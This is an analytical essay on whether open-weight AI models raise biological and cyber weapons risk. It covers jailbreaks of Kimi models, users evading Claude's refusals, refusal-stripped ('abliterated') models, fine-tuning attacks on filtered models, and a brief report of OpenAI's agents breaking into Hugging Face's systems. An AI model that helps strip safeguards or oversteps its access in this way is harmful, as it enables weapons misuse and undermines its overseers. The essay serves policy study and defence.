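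Anthropic doesn't say that these more permissive models had open weights. It first describes the alternative as a competitor's model, which could have been closed. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 models, for instance, refused very few of the dangerous prompts in SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark. Open models could fill the same role, since RAND found their safeguards cheap to remove and SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its dual-use biology tasks. But the case doesn't show that they did, and restricting them would not have blocked this route if a permissive closed model was available.

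The scientists' persistence is some evidence about marginal risk. They went through resellers and disguised their connections to reach Claude even though capable open models were free to download, presumably because they thought Claude was better or more convenient. If it was better, publishing an equally good model would give such people something they did not already have, and without the filters. But the bird flu scientist kept using two weak Claude models when open models at least as good were probably available, so habit or convenience may explain the persistence as much as quality does.

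Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells access to a closed model and competes with developers who give theirs away. It concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for verified users, which the developer of an open model cannot impose on people who download it.

In the same report, Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic says its own research shows that models trained this way can gain dangerous abilities in biology even when few of the answers concern biology. It also says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. If this is right, open models will gain some of the abilities of closed ones, however carefully the developers of closed models guard the weights. But Anthropic is making these claims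 about rivals it is in a dispute with.

Some of the findings are more credible because they are embarrassing for Anthropic. Its strongest evidence of substantial help involves one of its own recent models, Claude wrote code to get around Claude's refusals, and a ban lasted only days. A company interested only in promoting closed models would probably have left these details out, although they also support Anthropic's argument for verifying users.

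### Mindgard's test of two Kimi models

Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, found in July that it could jailbreak two models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, which summarises the BBC's report, says that the jailbroken models discussed bioweapons and assassinations, and offered further ideas of their own. The researchers did not establish whether any of the information would work.

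Mindgard therefore showed that the models would answer, but not that the answers were correct or more useful than a web search. It was not very surprising that the models answered, since Kimi K2.6 had refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER, which tests models without a jailbreak. The jailbreak may still matter for requests that the model normally refuses.

An April story had almost the same headline as some of the Kimi coverage, but the companies that responded to it make closed models. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, begins with David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before its release. According to SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected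 public information and did not enable real-world harm. Relman had the expertise to judge what he read, but neither his alarm nor the companies' reply measures uplift.

Vlădescu (2026), in *Un AI chinezesc învață pe oricine să facă arme biologice*, reports that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again about a week later, and published a blog post on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. Mindgard says that Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC had asked the company for comment. Moonshot then told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review, welcomed outside testing and was discussing the findings with Mindgard.

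In an email asking Mindgard for details, Moonshot also said that its model had generally refused such requests at a high rate in internal evaluations. This is hard to reconcile with the low refusal rates that SecureBio measured for K2.6 and Reflection measured for K3. Moonshot may have used more openly malicious prompts, which models tend to refuse more often. In any case, a model's ordinary refusal rate does not rebut a finding about its behavior after a jailbreak.

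### Hosted service or downloaded weights

Mindgard appears to have tested Moonshot's own service rather than downloaded copies of the models, though the press accounts do not state this outright. Mindgard said a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on the computing resources behind it and connect to the internet. ynet's *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת* identifies those resources as Moonshot's, whereas a downloaded copy would have run on equipment Mindgard owned or rented.

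The dates suggest the same for K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3's release date as 16 July and reports that Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, the day of Mindgard's first email. Mindgard's researchers therefore probably found the K3 jailbreak before they could have downloaded the model. K2.6 is available both as a free download and through Moonshot's service, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*.

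If Mindgard tested the hosted service, it found a kind of weakness that researchers also find in closed models. Moonshot can respond by changing its filters or closing accounts. An attacker who had fine-tuned a downloaded copy wouldn't need Mindgard's jailbreak. The finding would then be relevant mainly to people who use Kimi through Moonshot's service, and it would be weak evidence about the risk that open weights add.

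Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's. It says the wider campaign took place between May and July, which overlaps with Mindgard's tests. There is no evidence that any of Mindgard's requests were forwarded. But if the allegation is true, a researcher who wants to know what Kimi itself can do has a good reason to download the weights rather than use Moonshot's service.

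Few people could run these models at home. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Adevărul's *Un model AI dezvoltat de o companie chineză a oferit cercetătorilor informații*. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes, so it would take at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. K2.6, with one trillion parameters, would need at least seven, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on one.

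People can also use a copy of an open model that another company hosts. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's own service with a filter active, and on a third party's servers, which ran the official weights without that filter. A user can therefore avoid Moonshot's filter without buying hardware, though the other host may add its own. This is a better argument about open weights than the jailbreak, because fixing Moonshot's service would not protect copies running elsewhere.

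### How the Kimi story spread

By 30 September, outlets in several languages had rewritten the BBC's report. The table compares five of these versions, including a Greek one, Newsbomb's *Έκθεση*, with headlines translated where necessary. The caveat is that Mindgard did not check whether the answers would work.

| Outlet or author | Headline | Did the caveat survive? | Were open weights blamed? |
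|---|---|---|---|
| Mint | Kimi models "bypass guardrails" on bioweapons and assassinations | Yes | No, but raised as a wider debate |
| Adevărul | A Chinese company's model "offered researchers information" | Yes | No |
| Newsbomb | Chinese AI tools "gave instructions" for making bioweapons | Yes, loosely worded | No |
| ynet | Chinese models "taught researchers" to make bioweapons | Garbled | No, but raised as a wider debate |
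| Vlădescu | A Chinese AI "teaches anyone" to make bioweapons | Yes, under its own subheading | Partly, in a subheading on the danger of open-source systems |

Most of these articles kept the caveat in the text, so the exaggeration is mainly in the headlines. The clearest case is Vlădescu's headline, where "teaches anyone" implies that the lessons are correct and easy to get. The article itself says that the jailbreak took complex instructions and that nobody knows whether the advice is useful. ynet lost the caveat, apparently through a misreading, and reported that Mindgard had not yet confirmed whether it was satisfied with the answers. Even Mint's headline is slightly inaccurate, because the researchers bypassed the guardrails, not the models.

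*Kitajska umetna inteligenca dala navodila za izdelavo biološkega orožja* (2026), from Slovenia's Monitor, drew the most direct link to open weights. Its subheading says that the flaw had raised questions about the safety of open-source AI, and its text turns the models' output into "detailed instructions". The headline from the Bangladeshi site bdnews24, *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), at least makes clear that researchers had to break the safeguards first.

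Vlădescu and ynet both mention the first story as background to the second, writing that Anthropic had recently stopped attempts to use Claude for "malicious activity" that could support biological weapons. The phrase comes from the general opening of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had declined to judge the scientists' intentions, but within three weeks these articles about another company's model were describing their activity as malicious.

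Anthropic says it gave information from its investigations to government authorities, so officials may have acted on the cases without relying on or citing press reports. In its Kimi coverage, Mint reports that experts consulted by the BBC wanted more effort to identify and prosecute people who deliberately misuse AI. A company that keeps records of requests can help with that, but if someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, investigators would first have to find the computer.

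## Proposals to restrict open weights, from 2024 to 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to advise him on powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, published its review in July 2024 and advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet.

### NTIA's review

Biden's order had asked about the risks of people fine-tuning open models or removing their safeguards, the benefits of open models for research and innovation, and the measures that might manage both. It applied to "dual-use foundation models". Its first example of a dual-use ability was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

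NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the publication of weights, accept or promote openness, or keep evaluating models and prepare to act later. It chose the last option because it thought the evidence showed neither that restrictions were needed nor that they never would be.

NTIA's strict version of the marginal-risk test was likely to find no proven marginal risk, because none of the main published experiments on biological weapons had compared an open model without safeguards with the internet alone. With so little evidence, the test would give the same result whether the danger was small or nobody had measured it. NTIA's advice allowed for both possibilities.

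NTIA described monitoring as collecting evidence, judging it against indicators that officials had defined beforehand, and acting if the danger grew, possibly by restricting access. The indicators matter most because, without them, officials can keep testing models without ever having to make a decision.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, his administration encouraged open-weight models and also told CAISI to evaluate advanced systems for national security risks. CAISI has since tested several Chinese open models, so the government is collecting evidence much as NTIA suggested. However, CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K3 gives scores without specifying any level at which the government would act.

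### Hawley's bill on AI ties with China

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to separate American AI from China's. It would have banned imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, and exports of American AI technology to China. It would also have stopped American companies from investing in Chinese AI or doing AI research with Chinese partners.

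The bill's effect on people who download models depended on the meaning of "import". Analysts said the word could cover downloading DeepSeek's weights, since the files are Chinese technology and enter the country when downloaded. The bill relied on the penalties in export-control law, which go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. News outlets soon warned that DeepSeek users could go to jail. That was the maximum penalty under a plausible reading of the bill, but Hawley had not said he wanted users jailed.

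Without an exemption for published material, Hawley's bill could have restricted Llama as well as DeepSeek. An American company that publishes weights makes them available to people in China, and a court might have treated that as an export under the bill's export ban. Existing export rules generally include such an exemption.

Hawley argued that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would be used against the United States. His argument was about rivalry between states, and he cited no test of whether DeepSeek helps people make weapons. Amodei's remark about DeepSeek and biological weapons came about a week later. ChatBIT, the military chatbot reported the previous autumn, would have been poor support for an import ban because its developers had built it from an American model.

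Congress did not pass the bill. In 2026, officials discussed cutting off Chinese open models. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said their ideas echoed Hawley's.

### What officials considered after Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Some of the first reactions were exaggerated. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi criticised an Axios headline that claimed, based on one leaderboard, that China had erased America's AI lead. He thought K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. After a week of use, a Semafor columnist called the early technical verdict "kind of 'meh'".

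By then, officials were again discussing what to do about Chinese open models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List in 2025, which would have barred American access to them without a licence. It had also circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The White House had considered requiring American companies that hosted Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Two other offices had considered an official warning about Chinese developers. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all these efforts.

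K3 revived the idea, partly because some of those officials had left. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times, says the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) also lists emergency economic powers, a ban on government use and informal pressure on companies, such as hostile congressional hearings.

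No draft of a ban seems to have been published. Nearly everything known about these options comes from unnamed sources, so it is hard to tell a serious plan from an idea raised in a meeting. It is also unclear whether a ban would have covered people running downloaded weights at home or only companies offering the model to customers.

Officials' public complaint was about intellectual property. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for companies that did this covertly and on an industrial scale. Both were careful to defend open models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

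Moonshot denied distilling other companies' models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable had come out too late to have much effect on K3, as Just Security reports, while thezvi thought distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but was far from the full explanation. The dispute matters for trade law but has little bearing on weapons risk, because a model could be dangerous or harmless whether it was trained entirely on Moonshot's own data or copied from Claude.

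Fears about cyberattacks also contributed to the push for restrictions. None of these accounts describes an official citing a study of biological weapons.

### The government's test of Kimi K3

On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation of K3's cyber skills, which did not cover biology. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack. They also used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

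| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks where the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Completed network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

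K3 was therefore better than the best earlier open model but much worse than the best closed ones. By NTIA's test, its release added some cyber capability beyond what open weights already provided. The result gave little support to the view that America had lost its lead.

K3's single success deserves more attention than its average. The network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it, so the test was easier than attacking a well-run company. But somebody with a downloaded copy can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

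1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

The 10% is itself very uncertain. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The testers also switched off the service-level safeguards on the American closed models to measure their capabilities, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, so an ordinary attacker might get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that blocks the request. Comparing K3 with the protected closed models would have been more useful for deciding what K3's release added, but the evaluation did not do this.

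CAISI and UK AISI published these results four days before Moonshot released the weights. Monitoring of this kind can't work much earlier without a developer's cooperation. Officials still had no biological results, and no American agency could have made a Chinese company withhold the weights.

### Two letters and Anthropic's reply

On 22 July, 179 startups and investors, including the accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to the administration opposing restrictions. They argued that denying American startups access to foreign models would be "a tax on intelligence" while competitors abroad kept using them. They cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. These respondents may not represent American companies generally, and the open-weight models they used were not necessarily Chinese. The survey is still decent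 evidence that a broad ban would have hurt ordinary businesses.

Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Just Security's article appears to merge this letter with the earlier one, since it describes a single letter from 179 AI companies that OpenAI and Google later joined.

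The companies that signed the later letter acknowledged "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes their claim that open models let people find and fix vulnerabilities. This argument is reasonable for software, because a defender who finds a flaw can often patch it within days. It applies poorly to biology. A laboratory that learns how a virus could become more dangerous has no equally quick way to protect people, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

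Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes his concern that models could be "misused to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks". Amodei thought open weights were at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it. He also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

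Anthropic proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, including tests for biological risk before release. Amodei thought this was close to a consensus, and he may have been right about testing itself. But the same test would affect open and closed models differently. A closed model that gives dangerous advice on growing a virus could still pass once its developer adds a filter. If the legal test is based on what an attacker could do with the published files, an equally capable open model may pass only if it lacks the dangerous knowledge.

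This means that somebody can oppose a ban on open weights and still support a rule that would prevent some open releases. Equal testing isn't unfair for that reason, because the difference in risk is real. Amodei's biological argument is a forecast about capable models rather than a finding about K3, since no trial had shown that K3 or any other open model had reached a level that would justify withholding it.

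### Would a ban have worked?

A ban would have been hard to enforce against anyone determined to get the model. Another Just Security essay called the existing situation untenable but predicted that a rushed ban would fail because nobody can recall downloaded weights.

A ban on American use would mostly have restricted people who were not trying to build weapons. An Entity List designation or a rule for cloud companies would mainly have bound businesses, which have a lot to lose by breaking the law. A person planning a biological attack is already prepared to break more serious laws, and an attacker abroad would be outside American jurisdiction.

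It might still have made misuse somewhat harder. Few people can run K3 on their own hardware, so most would need a hosted copy. If American cloud companies could not offer one, a less skilled user would have to find a foreign host or rent hardware and set up the model there. That would probably deter a casual user more than a well-funded group.

Derivatives are a harder legal problem. Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban would apply to an American company running Chinese weights on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, and a version hosted in Europe. A company could, for instance, train K3 further on legal documents and sell the result under an American name. Exempting that product would make the ban easy to evade, but covering every derivative would require companies to trace the origins of models whose developers may not have documented them.

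The best example of a defensive use that restrictions could prevent came from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, the company tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. The example is convincing evidence that cyber defenders need an open model that will do this work, but it doesn't show that the model has to be Chinese. A trusted-access programme for defenders might also have solved the problem.

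Schnapper-Casteras argues that regulators and prosecutors should focus on "conduct, not code". The government could prosecute fraud and trade-secret theft, restrict access to advanced chips, and decline to buy Chinese models. He compares the alarm over open weights with the fights over encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021, neither of which ended in an outright ban.

This works well for distillation, where the complaint is about fake accounts and hidden access. It works less well for biological weapons, because prosecuting someone after a pandemic has begun protects very few people, and intelligence agencies may not detect planning done on a private computer. The comparison with encryption is also imperfect, because encryption can hide a plot, but a language model might supply some of the skill the plotters lack. How much this difference matters depends on whether models supply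 such skill, which the laboratory trials have not settled.

### The argument from irreversibility

People who favour restrictions argue that some caution is justified even when danger is unlikely, because a release is permanent. Startups and researchers lose six months of use if the government delays a harmless model by that long, but nobody can correct the mistake if a developer releases a dangerous one.

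It doesn't justify restricting every release, because every delay is certain to lose some benefit. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the estimates. For example, if a delay loses society 1 unit of benefit and a harmful release would do 1,000 units of harm, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that harm by more than 1 in 1,000. Nobody had the evidence to say whether delaying K3 would meet a threshold like this. If an equally capable model is already public, delaying K3 hardly lowers the chance of harm.

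The fact that released weights cannot be recalled is therefore a better argument for testing models before release than for banning them afterwards, when most of the chance to prevent misuse has gone.

Critics of Chinese models also raised concerns unrelated to weapons. The Just Security essay that rejected a rushed ban cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when given prompts on politically sensitive subjects. This could justify keeping DeepSeek out of government systems, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek would help a terrorist.

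The press gave less evidence for its biological claims. Semafor's columnist cited safety advocates' argument that open models could help terrorists develop bioweapons, and supported it by noting how readily closed models refuse questions about biology. He thought that current Chinese open models could not do much damage. In October, CBS News introduced the dangers of open weights with the scientists whom Anthropic had caught using Claude, a closed model. It then reported that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", meaning that somebody has removed their refusals. That is good evidence that uncensored models are easy to find, but not that they contain the knowledge needed to make a weapon.

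### Who stood to gain

Almost everyone in the dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models. Startups wanted cheap models and did not want to depend on a few suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models. They faced low-priced competition from K3, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner at a venture capital firm with investments in AI.

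David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accused the leading developers of closed models of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that such companies or their allies came to the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals.

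These reports don't necessarily contradict Amodei's denial, because a company can ask for sanctions on particular competitors without asking for a ban on open weights. OpenAI's position was harder to follow, because it signed the letter defending open weights while one of its executives warned of "full AI communism". The company said that open and closed models both had a role and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. OpenAI might sincerely hold that view, and would also profit from it, because it publishes some open models and sells better closed ones.

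Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the fight was mostly about money and market power. He may well be right about the motives, but they don't show whether a given model is dangerous. The public debate included much argument about competition but no new biological test, so readers had little besides motives to judge by.

The administration backed away from a ban after the protests, at least for a time, and turned to making American models more competitive. In August, it adopted a voluntary framework for companies to submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, which states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

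Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, since it depends on cooperation. That is fair, but the framework is also an odd fit for American developers, because the government built it around closed models even though testing before release matters most for open-weight models, whose release can't be undone.

### The Senate talks

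In September, Senate majority leader John Thune was discussing a more general law with Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The law would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of models it considered unsafe, and developers to be able to challenge the decision in federal court.

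Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test models. Nobody had yet explained what "reasonable" would mean. It might mean good filters for a closed model, but for an open model a court would have to decide whether the developer is responsible when other people remove its safeguards, much as supporters of liability had argued after the Llama 2 hackathon.

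Neither Reuters report mentions open weights or foreign developers. A power to block releases would work better for open models than a power to withdraw them, because officials would act before the weights were public. But the proposal covered only the most advanced models. If that meant the most advanced at any given time, an open model several months behind the leaders might never be covered. If it meant models above a fixed level of ability, the law would cover open models once they reached that level.

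One Senate aide gave the design of nuclear or biological weapons as an example of the risks, and Cruz mentioned biological and nuclear threats in a post. Neither cited a study, and the argument is weaker for nuclear weapons because the main obstacle to building them is obtaining fissile material. Okaz, a Saudi newspaper, reported the talks alongside the five Claude cases. Those cases involved trained scientists using a closed model, though a reader could easily take them as the evidence behind the proposal.

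Trump was an obstacle to the talks because he said in mid-September that existing laws were adequate. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, so in January Thune and Cruz will lose the posts from which they had been leading the negotiations.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a more detailed bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It came from a 269-page draft they had released in June, before K3 existed, so the K3 debate can't have prompted it.

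The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duties, based on the developer's size.

| Developer | Additional threshold, over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan, with a yearly audit |
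| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) appears to cover open models. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, which describes an open release. The definitions also give publishing weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment, so a developer that first offers a model through its own service and later releases the weights, as Moonshot did with K3, could have to assess it twice. The sponsors mention no exemption for open weights in their summary.

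Many open models could still escape through the computing threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. If a model uses 50 billion of them, reaching the threshold would take

10²⁶ / (6 × 50 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or about 330 trillion. A smaller model could know a lot about viruses and stay well below that. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could not bring in such a model if tests showed that it was dangerous.

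The bill also seems to cover foreign developers, because its definitions refer to companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce" and set no nationality requirement. Its fines of up to $1 million a day would be much harder to enforce against a company that publishes model files from Beijing than against one with American offices and customers.

The bill is unusually precise about weapons. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by giving help that is "not publicly available" with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. This puts the concept of marginal risk into law. The bill also excludes information available in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot).

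That last condition could prevent the gradual drift that worried OpenAI's researchers. Suppose Model A explains a dangerous step that no book or website describes, and its developer publishes the weights. A year later, another company releases Model B with the same knowledge. Compared with other open models, Model B adds nothing new. Under the FRONTIER Act's exclusion, Model B's developer can't use Model A as an excuse. The developer could still argue that Model A's help had become "publicly available" under the main definition. The sponsors' summary, which shortens the exclusion to "publicly accessible information", doesn't resolve the question.

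The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, though this power would work much better on closed models. A developer could publish its risk report on the same day as the weights, and an independent assessor who discovered an imminent danger would have up to 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. An order on the fourth day could still cut off every user of a closed model, but if the model were open, thousands of copies might already exist and the order could only stop the developer from distributing more. A compulsory gap between the report and the release would help, like the two weeks for which Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights.

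The FRONTIER Act has no findings section, so it cites no weapons study. Such a study is less necessary for the Act than for a ban, because most of the Act's duties are to test, report and plan. To use the emergency power, officials would have to make a written finding about a particular model. A finding about biological risk would have to be based on better tests than those available for K3.

OpenAI endorsed the idea of independent evaluators inside leading companies, along with three bills on biological data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible House vote in December.

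By 1 December, the bill's future depended mostly on Trahan. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would let states keep stricter AI laws, require more reporting of safety incidents and add audits of AI systems that help build new ones. None of the reported changes concerned open weights. The more urgent argument about China in Congress that month was over chips, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. Lawmakers were trying to add tighter export controls to the annual defence bill.

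## Filtering training data and screening DNA orders

Analysts have proposed several ways to reduce biological misuse without banning open weights. Before releasing a model, developers can remove hazardous biology texts from its training data so that it can provide less information about the subject. Later, when someone tries to buy DNA, the companies that make it to order can check what the customer wants and who the customer is, regardless of which model the customer consulted.

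### Removing texts before training

Removing a model's refusals, as outsiders did with Llama 2, exposes knowledge that the model already has. Filtering hazardous texts out of the training data would leave less of that knowledge to expose.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested training-data filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, roughly a seventeenth the size of gpt-oss-120b. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, filtered for some models and unfiltered for others.

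Their filter had two stages. A program searched every document for terms on a list that another language model had compiled from biology texts. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data without further checks. A small classifier then sorted the remaining documents into hazardous material and ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training.

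In the stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8.4% of the main training set. "Pathogen" was one of the terms, so this could easily have removed harmless documents, such as an article about hospital hygiene. In the milder version, the team used the classifier to restore harmless documents in the final phase of training, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%.

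The team measured hazardous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on subjects related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a harder format that prevented the models from comparing options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not decline.

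That last result is limited evidence of how filtering affects a model's usefulness to biologists. The team left virology and medical genomics out of its tests of general knowledge because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. The experiment therefore can't show how much less useful the filtered models would be to virologists, who would probably miss the removed texts most.

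### Retraining a filtered model

Anyone with the weights can try to teach a model what the developer filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of the relevant biology text, and the filtered models still resisted it. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best of these safeguards, disrupts a finished model's processing of hazardous text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not undo the effect of filtering.

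This is a big improvement, though the attack was still a cheap one. It took about 17 hours on two processors. If each costs $3 an hour to rent, that comes to

17 × 2 × $3 ≈ $100.

The adversary in OpenAI's worst-case test had at least $1 million, nearly 10,000 times as much. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, and such an adversary would also need more text, because the team had already gone through its collection twice. But the experiment doesn't show that filtering would stop a company or a state laboratory.

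An attacker can also supply the missing facts without retraining the model. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made this attack harder, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model may add little. This is only partly reassuring, because they designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the abstract. The test therefore measured whether a model could find an answer on the page, not whether a filtered model could combine several papers into a workable plan or explain why an experiment had failed. Beginners are more likely to need help with those tasks.

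The developer of a closed model could turn this limitation into an advantage by giving the missing texts only to trusted users, but the developer of an open model can't control who supplies them.

The team also tried training models on documents that another model had rewritten to contain false biology. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that fine-tuning specialised biological models could in some cases quickly restore knowledge that developers had filtered out.

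OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data, yet the version without refusals still scored far above experts on long written answers about biological threats. A model trained on unfiltered data might have scored higher still, but OpenAI did not report that comparison. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers who mention filtering, including OpenAI, do not explain precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of how well these filters work.

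Filtering also doesn't affect models that are already public. An attacker who can't get enough information from a new model can go back to an unfiltered one, so filtering mainly limits what each new release adds. It becomes much more useful if every developer near the frontier adopts it and older models are far less capable than new ones. Steph Guerra, who led RAND's tests of open models, said in a RAND interview that it was unclear whether anyone would ever manage to build tamper-resistant safeguards.

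### Checking what people order

Many laboratories buy DNA from suppliers, which make it from a sequence the customer sends as a text file. Suppliers that screen orders look for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They also check the customer's identity and whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. They can refuse or report a suspicious order.

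An attacker who planned with an uncensored open model needs the same DNA as one who used a closed model or a textbook. Fine-tuning a model can't remove a DNA supplier's screening of orders, and the screening doesn't require the model developer's help. It can also stop a trained biologist, whom a model's refusals might hardly slow down. But it applies only to attacks that require bought DNA, so it does nothing about chemical weapons, for instance, or a pathogen that somebody already has.

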